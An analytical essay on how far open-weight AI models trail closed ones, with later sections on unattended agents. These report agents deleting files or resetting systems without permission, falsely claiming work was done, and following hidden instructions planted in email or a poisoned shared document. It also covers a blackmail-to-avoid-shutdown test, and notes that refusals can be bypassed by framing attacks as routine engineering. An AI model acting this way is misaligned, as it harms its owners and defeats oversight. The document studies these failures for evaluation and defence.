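All these lags measure how long ago closed models reached the level of current open-weight models. Forecasts of how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model can give a much longer lag. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models on Epoch's index and estimated that they would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. On the same index, Kimi K3 matched the level closed models had reached about five months earlier. K3.1 Pro may have matched Mythos Preview sooner than forecast. By November, it had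 passed Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and scaling01 had rated Fable 5 about equal to Mythos Preview. But the forecast used Epoch's index, where models can rank differently.

### The same model on different tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time, on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI (2026) ran different tests and found the model similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

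Estimates of Kimi K3's lag vary similarly. scaling01 puts it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index, whose makers chose by hand how much each benchmark counts. Epoch uses the results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates models. Its index also includes difficult mathematics, where K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 therefore considers Epoch's index the better measure of general ability. For someone choosing an agent, though, Artificial Analysis's emphasis on agent tasks is an advantage, and part of the longer lag on Epoch's index reflects mathematics that the agent may never need.

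The gap varies by task, even within agent work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts K3 half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and five points behind Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of software engineering. On GDPval-AA v2, which covers professional office work, Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points, so a judge would prefer its work in about 63 percent of comparisons. The gap is widest on long records. In a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41 percent. Most of Mozilla's figures come from the models' developers.

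A forum study from spring 2026 compared how far open models trail closed ones on public and private benchmarks. It set thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 reached 4.3 months later. Across about 110 crossings, the recent lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The study suggests that developers of open models may be leaving test questions in their training data, training towards the tests, or both.

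| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own comparison | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | chosen by DeepSeek | about 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 16 benchmarks, some held out | about 8 months |
| Forum study | best models, spring 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Forum study | best models, spring 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
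| Epoch AI | average since January 2026 | Epoch's index | 4 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | 2.1 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | 3.1 months |

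Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, although three eras are very few for a trend and 6 months is well over half of 8.5. The forum study instead found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Both findings can be true, because open-weight models can catch the first model of an era quickly while newer closed models move further ahead. Cloutier and colleagues also rely on public tests,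 where the lag is shorter.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI compares models with item response theory, a method from school testing. The model treats each AI system as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that model i solves task j is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the task's difficulty. CAISI fits the values that best predict all the recorded successes and failures. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. Because the method estimates difficulty separately, CAISI can compare models that did not all take the same tests.

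CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of success are about 14 times higher, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI calculates the lag by plotting the best American and best Chinese models by release date and fitting a line to each group. This measures the gap between countries, which matches the gap between closed and open models only as long as the best Chinese models are open.

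The formula gives each model a single ability score, which hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics competition, but on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. In May, CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test it listed under abstract reasoning. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 listed no abstract reasoning test. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out. The apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may partly reflect the change in subjects.

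### SWE-bench Verified and PortBench

The largest disagreement between tests in CAISI's results is between two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and PortBench. SWE-bench Verified is public, and CAISI used 489 of its issues, which come from 12 popular projects such as Django and matplotlib. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the agent has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the percentage of hidden tests that the new version passes.

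| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified (%) | PortBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | closed | 73 | 41 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the held-out test. Chance could explain much of the 6-point gap, which is about twice its standard error, but not the 36-point gap, which is seven times its standard error.

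One possible cause is contamination, where a model's training data includes a test's tasks or answers. The fixes for SWE-bench's issues are on GitHub, so any developer that trains on public code has to filter them out. A milder version can occur without leaked answers, because the practice tasks that developers build from GitHub issues have the same form as SWE-bench's. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by building practice environments that closely resemble the tests. A model trained this way does get better at fixing reported bugs, but may improve much less at rewriting a whole program.

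The closed models' scores in the table show that contamination either isn't the whole explanation or isn't limited to open models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, scores almost the same as GLM-5.2 on both tests. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 17 on PortBench. The two tests probably measure partly different skills, and PortBench may separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply because it requires consistent work on an entire program. Without comparable scores on older, uncontaminated issues from the same projects, nobody can tell how much each cause contributes. A buyer who saw only the public score would expect GLM-5.2 to do nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on new software work, but on at least one kind it does about half as well.

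GLM-5.2 does much better on another independent test, with Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) placing it level with GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA v2, the test of office work. Language models judge that test by comparing finished documents, and they can still rate a report highly when it contains a wrong figure. PortBench runs the finished program, so a wrong calculation fails a test. This difference in scoring may explain part of the gap between the two results, along with real differences in what the model does well.

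### Objections to the held-out results

Nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, so Z.ai cannot see which programs its model failed to port, and outsiders cannot check whether the hidden tests reject valid solutions. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in how American models compare with Chinese ones.

CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 Pro look worst. A set chosen in advance can still be unrepresentative, but PortBench has little influence on the overall estimate. Software was one of five equally weighted subjects in May and included both PortBench and SWE-bench Verified, so PortBench carried at most a tenth of the weight. CAISI also used the prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. The forum study is the best outside support, because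 it found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks that other organisations run.

Two problems with those private benchmarks make the lag look longer than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use an outside host, where a faulty chat template or parser can lower the score. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. CAISI avoided the first problem by running the models on servers it rented and checking the results against published scores.

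Another objection is that CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent program, or harness, although developers tune their models for particular harnesses. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, harness and token limits. Using one harness makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it doesn't show how well each model can do in the harness that suits it best. Kimi K3 scored about the same in Moonshot's harness and in a simple public one, so the harness seems unlikely to explain a 36-point gap.

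The token limit could matter more. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million on PortBench. Output tokens count in full and new input tokens count 23 percent. All input tokens, including the record that the harness resends at every step, count another 2 percent. An agent that writes 500 tokens per step and receives 1,500 in tool results would use up its budget after roughly 140 steps on SWE-bench Verified and 200 on PortBench. By then, resending the record would account for about 80 percent of the PortBench budget. Models that write more get fewer steps. GLM-5.2 writes more than other leading open-weight models, with 43,000 output tokens per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. CAISI does not report how many attempts ran out of tokens, but GLM-5.2's PortBench score may be too low for an owner who can let an agent run all night.

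CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards in its capability tests to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get versions that may refuse or block some of the work, especially in security. Barry puts the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

### Closed models that the public cannot use

Most estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had the model for months before that. Amazon's Ergo matched Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, so Ergo was 175 days behind at its release. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, and its own employees had used a version since 24 February. If Mythos Preview was at least as capable as Fable 5, as scaling01 estimates, Ergo's lag becomes 238 days measured from the limited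 release and 280 days measured from the start of internal use.

scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models in mid-2026 because of uncertainty over the rules for releasing them, and that this made Kimi K3 look closer than it was. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new. GPT-4 was finished 218 days before its release, and they put the delay between Mythos and Fable 5 at about 114 days.

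Someone choosing between models available today can ignore unreleased ones. For a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes downloadable, the right starting point is when someone first detects the ability, which may happen inside a company before release. Counting from then gives a longer lag, but the government has that extra time only if the company shares what it finds.

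### Measured time horizons

METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that agents complete half the time, offer a lag in units of work. Applying Raschka's rule to METR's data from June 2025 gives the following lags:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | 50% horizon (minutes) | First closed model at that level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2.2 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 |
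| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5.2 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18.5 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 26.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31.2 | o1, December 2024 | 5.7 |

These time horizon estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for R1-0528 runs from 13 to 64 minutes. OpenAI's o3, the best closed model in the data, has an estimated horizon of 92 minutes, with an interval from 46 to 169. METR also spent only about one working day adapting its harness to each open-weight model, less than it had spent on some closed ones, so the open-weight models may have been capable of more.

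METR added gpt-oss-120b to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. K2 Thinking's time horizon was just under an hour, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. METR's later updates, up to May 2026, added only closed models. Testing an open-weight model takes extra work because METR needs a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

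When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, leaving some out because they had been far from the frontier at release. According to the forum writer louismegatron, the new estimates included no Chinese model. This casts doubt on Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag, which cites the new estimates as its source. Mozilla also reports that the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A fit with few or no recent open models cannot support the implication that open models will soon catch up.

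louismegatron argues from the older data that a Chinese model given two attempts at each task roughly matches its American rival. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that something can identify the successful one.

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on work that needs judgment than on coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Lags measured on tasks with automatic checks may therefore be weak evidence about open-ended work, where even the leading models do poorly.

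### What a lag means for unattended work

A constant lag does not hold open-weight models at a constant level. If the horizon of closed models doubles every T months and open models trail by d months, the closed horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(d/T)

If time horizons double every four months, the pace METR found for frontier models, and open-weight models trail by eight months, closed models have horizons four times as long. That ratio stays the same over a year, while both horizons grow eightfold. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. An open-weight model would have reached that level in June 2026 with a four-month lag, or in October with an eight-month lag. These dates are extrapolations, and none of the open-weight horizons listed above is close to 12 hours.

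CAISI's own runs of SWE-bench Verified show how quickly the absolute level has risen:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | SWE-bench Verified, run by CAISI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 44.6 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 73.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 75.3 |

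The figures up to K2 Thinking come from CAISI's evaluation of that model in late 2025, and CAISI may have changed its test conditions since. Contamination could also explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it, because the horizons on METR's private tasks rose over the same period, from 27 minutes for R1 to almost an hour for K2 Thinking.

The lag does not show whether an agent is reliable enough to work unsupervised, because open-weight and closed agents can perform similarly and both be unreliable. Mozilla concludes from its estimate that under eight hours "either model does the job", but a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half the time on 12-hour tasks, and a model with a shorter horizon fails on them more often. GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models in June with 27 percent on τ³-banking, a test of customer service at a bank. That score is far too low for unsupervised work,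 whatever the best closed model scores.

Someone who wants to self-host a model for a particular job has to wait until a downloadable one is good enough for it. Closed models usually reach that level first, and the lag is roughly how much longer the self-hoster has to wait. After that, the self-hoster can keep using the model for that job even if closed models move further ahead.

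## What happens when people leave the agents to run

An agent is fit to work alone when its owner gains more by leaving it running than by watching it. Three tests help to tell such a system from a demonstration: people other than its makers depend on it for real work, it runs for hours without correction, and its errors cost less than its work is worth. The last test amounts to an inequality. Leaving the agent alone pays, on average, if

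p · V > C + e · L

Here p is the share of jobs the agent completes, V is the value of a completed job, C is the cost of running the agent once, e is the chance of a harmful error, and L is the average loss from such an error.

Suppose the guesthouse's owner gives all booking changes to an agent. Each change saves ten minutes, worth 4 euros, and costs 20 cents to run. The agent completes 95 percent of them, and a harmful error, such as cancelling another guest's room, costs 100 euros. The agent pays for itself if such errors occur in fewer than 3.6 percent of changes. The owner could also spend two minutes, worth 80 cents, checking each result before it takes effect. If the check catches every harmful error, it is worth doing when they occur in more than 0.8 percent of changes. Between 0.8 and 3.6 percent, the agent saves money even without checks, but it saves more with them.

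Software repair meets this cost condition most easily, because checking a repair is cheap and a failed one is easy to discard.

### Real use, mostly through hosting companies

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Six days later, Lambert (2026) called it the first open-weight model that "feels right" as a general agent in coding harnesses, in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. Lambert had used it in Claude Code to prepare material for a course on post-training. Lambert compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 204 days before GLM-5.2, and had predicted an explosion in the use of open models once one reached that level.

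A few days of use by one expert is weak evidence for a threshold. Lambert had not tried GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.7, so an earlier model may already have crossed it. Praise from other researchers and commentators who tried GLM-5.2 adds a little support. But Lambert was supervising the work. Claude Code sometimes tried to send the model images, which made the hosting company's service unusable for that session until Lambert cleared the context by hand, so an unattended run would have stopped.

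Cloutier and colleagues describe the same change over a longer period. DeepSeek-R1 was famous in early 2025, but they say nobody used it for economically valuable work. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic earns its revenue from. As evidence of demand, they report that the hosting company Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API processed at the end of March.

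Token counts make agent use look larger than it is, because a harness resends the whole record at every step. The 300-call task estimated earlier sends about 90 million tokens, so 40 trillion tokens would cover only about 440,000 such tasks. The Fireworks total also includes uses other than agents. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their combined benchmarks. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, also finds that closed models are more robust than open models with similar scores. It predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation, where an owner can learn in advance which jobs the model handles well.

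Usage figures for personal agents point more directly to unattended work. Hermes Agent, a free program from the company Nous Research, runs continuously, keeps a memory across sessions, starts jobs on a schedule and writes reusable instructions for itself from experience. Many of its users send their requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to hosts of many different models. OpenRouter's *Hermes Agent* page lists the ten models that the program used most in one month of autumn 2026:

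| Models | Tokens in the month | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Flash models (three versions) | 22.9 trillion | 57% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 5.4 trillion | 13% |
| Solar Mini 4, MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Step 5 Preview | 8.5 trillion | 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.1 trillion | 8% |

People who run always-on agents through OpenRouter mostly choose small, cheap models with public weights. This is good evidence that open-weight agents have real users, but it covers only hosted use. OpenRouter ranks only public programs that opt into tracking, and it never receives requests to models running on users' own machines.

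Nobody knows how many people host the model themselves, though it is fairly easy to do. Nous Research's *LLM and Model Providers* explains how to connect Hermes Agent to a private server that runs vLLM or Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Interconnects calls local and personal agents a kind of "dark matter" in the market for open models, potentially very large but mostly ignored. Success on a hosting company's servers shows what the weights can do, but private owners may not get the same results because they have to find and fix faults in chat templates and parsers themselves.

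### What Agent Arena measures

The company Arena runs public leaderboards of AI models. Its Agent Arena scores agents on jobs that people bring to its website, such as writing code, looking things up or making documents. The site chooses the model for each session at random, so no model can score well by attracting easy jobs. For each signal of success, a model's score is

effect of model m = average outcome with m − average outcome with a randomly chosen model

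and the headline score is the average over five signals. 问舟 reports the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro from more than 17,500 sessions. The descriptions of the signals below follow the method that Arena published in June.

| Signal | What counts as good | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user approves the final result | not given | +3.9% |
| Praise vs complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | +1.3% | +7.7% |
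| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after a correction | not given | +6.5% |
| Shell-command reliability | The agent soon gets a command to work after one has failed | −4.5% | +7.9% |
| Tool hallucination | The agent calls no tool that does not exist | not given | about −0.5% |
| Average | | +0.9% | +5.1% |

K3.1 Pro's tool hallucination score is calculated from the other figures, on the assumption that all five signals count equally. The score suggests that the model called missing tools about as often as the average model, so its lead comes from the other four signals.

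K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall. Its lead over the average model is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the first score would be about 1.2 points even if only a tenth of the sessions ended with a clear approval or disapproval. The overall rank is less informative because it depends on which rivals are listed. In June, GLM-5.2 had also been first among open-weight models, and had ranked tenth overall (Arena, 2026).

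Arena revised its method on 18 November. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked K3.1 Pro 24th of 69 models. That index covers only coding work, so the lower rank does not necessarily mean that the model did worse than before. On the same page, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores 1,127 points at a median cost of $0.20 per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1,380 at $8.60. However, the closed GPT-6.1 Terra scores 1,190 at $0.22 on its medium setting, so open-weight models are not clearly the cheapest for a given quality of work.

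Agent Arena is better evidence of everyday usefulness than any fixed benchmark, but it mostly measures supervised work. In one week's data, sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls, and fewer than 3 percent had very long chains of them. Arena found that people usually begin by handing over a whole job, but after the first reply they take back control far more often than they give the agent more freedom. The shell-command score is the most informative about unattended work because the agent gets its feedback from the machine, while the praise and steerability scores depend on a person watching.

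Some agents also present unfinished work as complete. Arena calls this bluffing and considers it rare but more serious than openly incomplete work. In October, the company began to score such conduct separately. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) lists three signals, which are unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Across 27 models and 90,000 sessions, Arena (2026) found that newer generations did better, but even leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they had never run.

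### Runs of hours and days

In the spring of 2026, Zhipu had GLM-5.1 build a Linux-style desktop with no starting code. *Z.ai Gears GLM-5.1 for Long-Running Agentic Work* reports the company's claim that this took eight hours. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* describes the result as a web application that works like a desktop, so it was not a new operating system. A person wrote the opening prompt and gave no further instructions. Zhipu chose which run to publicise, so the demonstration shows that such a run can succeed, but not how often.

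In a second test by Zhipu, models had to make programs for graphics processors run faster, and each made about 1,200 tool calls. GLM-5 stopped improving early and reached a speedup of 2.6 times. GLM-5.1 kept finding improvements for longer and reached 3.6 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2 times and was still improving at the end. People chose the programs and the measure of success, but the agents could then keep going without supervision because they learned whether each change had helped by timing the new version. Kimi K2.6 had the same kind of feedback when it spent 12 hours speeding up a program. Good results from such runs are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform on work where nothing measures progress.

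Operating a computer system is closer to ordinary unattended work. Moonshot reports on its Kimi site that an agent running on K2.6 worked autonomously for five days for the team that maintains the company's reinforcement learning systems. The agent monitored the systems for faults and handled them from alert to resolution, and Moonshot published a redacted log of its work. This is the longest documented run by an open-weight agent on a real job, and it partly passes the first two tests. But Moonshot had made the agent and set up the systems it looked after, so its engineers could presumably repair whatever the agent broke. A small firm without such engineers would take a larger risk with the same agent.

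### Assistants that are always on

OpenClaw is a free program, similar to Hermes Agent, that connects a language model to messaging services, files, a command line and a memory. It can run for weeks, but the model does not run the whole time. By default, the program runs the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist stored in a file. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code and the program sends no message. The owner or the agent can also schedule jobs for particular times. Between turns, the agent's memory consists of files, which the program loads back into the model's context window.

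In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the best account of such agents in use. In February 2026, they gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line, each on its own rented virtual machine. Kimi K2.5 ran four of the agents and Claude Opus 4.6 ran two. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and tried to break them.

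People started most of what the agents did. The agents rarely set up scheduled jobs unless their owners told them to, and usually asked for detailed instructions instead. Even Ash, an agent whose owner had told it to act on its own, did this. The agents needed a lot of human help to set up the email accounts. Scheduled jobs often failed until an OpenClaw update on 10 February, so people restarted them or messaged the agent to check its email.

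One owner took several days to fix an instruction to check email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept answering the same messages because the instruction didn't define when a message was finished. The owner first had the agent invent a way to track its replies, and finally limited it to unread messages. These agents failed when measured by hours without correction, although they were switched on the whole time. Newer systems may well need less help, because K2.5 is older than the K2.6 model that ran for five days, and part of the trouble came from OpenClaw.

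The agents also did damage. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash told it a secret by email, then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it offered to reset its whole email client and did so when the researcher agreed. Ash lost access to its mail and had not made sure that the secret was gone. In several other cases, an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the machine showed that it was not.

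Shapira's (2026) agent-by-agent summary of *Agents of Chaos* shows where the other K2.5 agents failed:

- **Jarvis** refused to share emails containing a social security number and bank details. When a researcher asked it to forward the same emails, it did so at once.
- **Ash and Flux** passed messages back and forth for about an hour after someone had told each to answer the other, and then ended the exchange themselves.
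- **Quinn** returned an unexplained error on politically sensitive topics. Shapira attributes this to the model provider's content restrictions, so the agent presumably used a hosted copy of K2.5.
- **Ash** accepted a stranger as its owner because the stranger had copied the owner's display name. It then overwrote its own instruction files and gave the stranger administrator access.

The Claude agents made serious mistakes too, including running commands for people who had no right to give them orders. The study's results can't be used to rank the two models, because the researchers tested Ash far more than any other agent and counted cases rather than measuring rates. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting several people give orders to one agent. Letting only the owner message an agent avoids many of these failures, but strangers can still reach it through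 the emails, documents and websites it reads.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent carries them out instead of its owner's task. The attack can work because the harness puts the owner's request and the email into the same input for the language model. Markers show where each part came from, but only training makes the model treat the email as information rather than as instructions.

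*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent, Ash, that rejected more than 14 attempts to give it unauthorised instructions, including commands in coded text, in images and behind false claims of authority. But Ash had also helped a researcher write a "constitution" in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added "holidays" with instructions attached. Ash already trusted the document and did not recheck it, and it tried to shut down other agents and remove people from the chat server.

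CAISI measures this weakness in a simulated office with email, calendar and documents. NIST published CAISI's first results for open-weight models in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on DeepSeek-R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details. The ratio does not show how often attacks succeeded, since it could mean 60 percent against 5 percent, or 6 percent against 0.5 percent.

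By July 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did much better. CAISI tested it with 31 publicly known attacks, using four harmful goals and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, the testers found the attack that worked best on one set of cases, then measured how often it succeeded on new ones. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

Public attacks are easier to resist because developers can train against them, so CAISI also used an automated system that keeps inventing attacks for a particular model and tries them one after another. Breaking GLM-5.2 took more attempts than breaking the other open-weight models, but fewer than breaking the closed US models. This part of the test covered only one harmful goal and one place to hide the attack, with five runs per model, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The closed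 models also ran with their developers' external safeguards, which may account for some of their lead. Someone who hosts GLM-5.2 gets only the protection trained into the weights unless they add their own filters.

The test with invented attacks is more relevant to a self-hosted agent. An attacker who knows which model the agent uses can download the same weights and try messages in private until one works. Sending repeated attacks to the real agent also takes little effort. If each malicious email independently has a one in 200 chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has a 39 percent chance of at least one success. At one in 20 per email, the attacker's chance is over 99 percent. An agent that reads its email day and night gives the attacker many opportunities, and a hijacked agent may not mention the attack in its report to the owner.

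### Whether the model would refuse

An agent that follows a hidden instruction might still refuse a plainly harmful step, so refusals could act as a second defence. DeepSeek-R1-0528 offered little such protection. When NIST's testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, it responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of ten tasks that required it to write working attacks on a browser's software, over as many as 300 turns each. Those tasks stated no malicious purpose, which explains the difference. In tests by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting such work. An attacker can therefore often avoid a refusal by presenting harmful work as routine engineering.

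In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The network was deliberately built with a way in and had no defenders, and the testers gave K3 its initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, so all these results describe only the model as its developer released it.

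### The independent audit of Kimi K3

*Agents of Chaos* tested K2.5 with real tools and real people, but the main independent audit of K3's conduct, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), used written scenarios. Agarwal tested K3 both on Moonshot's own service and as a copy hosted by the company Together. In one scenario, taken from Anthropic's research, a model in a fictional company could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Agarwal gave K3 this scenario 100 times in each set-up.

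| Test of Kimi K3 | Moonshot's service, with reasoning and filter | Together's copy, without reasoning or filter |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct in the blackmail scenario | 4% | 22 to 26% |
| Honesty under pressure (1.00 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade people of ideas that undermine control | 7% | 95% |

The range for blackmail reflects two ways of judging the answers. In the same scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro misbehaved 98 percent of the time, GPT-4o 13 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. K3 did not misbehave in two other scenarios, one about leaking secrets and one about letting a person die. It refused 86.5 percent of unsafe requests without the filter and only 4 percent of harmless ones.

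The gap between the two columns is too large to be chance, but this design cannot isolate the cause because the set-ups differ in hosting company, filter and use of reasoning. A self-hosted K3 would usually match neither set-up, because it would run without a filter but with reasoning switched on. Agarwal treats the figures from Moonshot's service as a lower bound on misconduct.

K3 also usually identified the scenarios as tests. Agarwal read 100 records by hand, and all of them contained an explicit statement that K3 was being tested; 53 named Anthropic. A model that identifies a test may behave differently in real use, but these results show no simple link between identifying a test and misbehaving. Without the filter, K3 identified the test in 98 percent of the scenarios about a death and 91 percent of those about blackmail, but misbehaved only in the blackmail scenarios.

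Each of these tests was a single prompt and a single answer, without tools. They show what K3 writes when a prompt puts it under pressure, but they are weak evidence of what an agent with real access to email would do after hundreds of steps, which is the situation an absent owner has to worry about.

### Why the public record is so short

Most of what outsiders know about agents acting against their users' wishes concerns closed models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention:

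| Where METR found the incident | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that asked to remain anonymous | 2 |

In 25 of the cases, the agent both exceeded its task and hid something. In five, its deception could have fooled a user who looked closely. Every case came to light because a developer or a professional evaluator examined the records and published or shared what they found. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

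A self-hosted agent has no provider that could examine its records. Its owner may never read them, may not recognise a problem in them, and has little reason to publish an embarrassing one. If owners noticed 5 percent of incidents and reported one in ten of those, 1,000 incidents would produce five public reports. The small number of known cases therefore doesn't show whether self-hosted agents are safer than closed ones, equally safe or much less safe.

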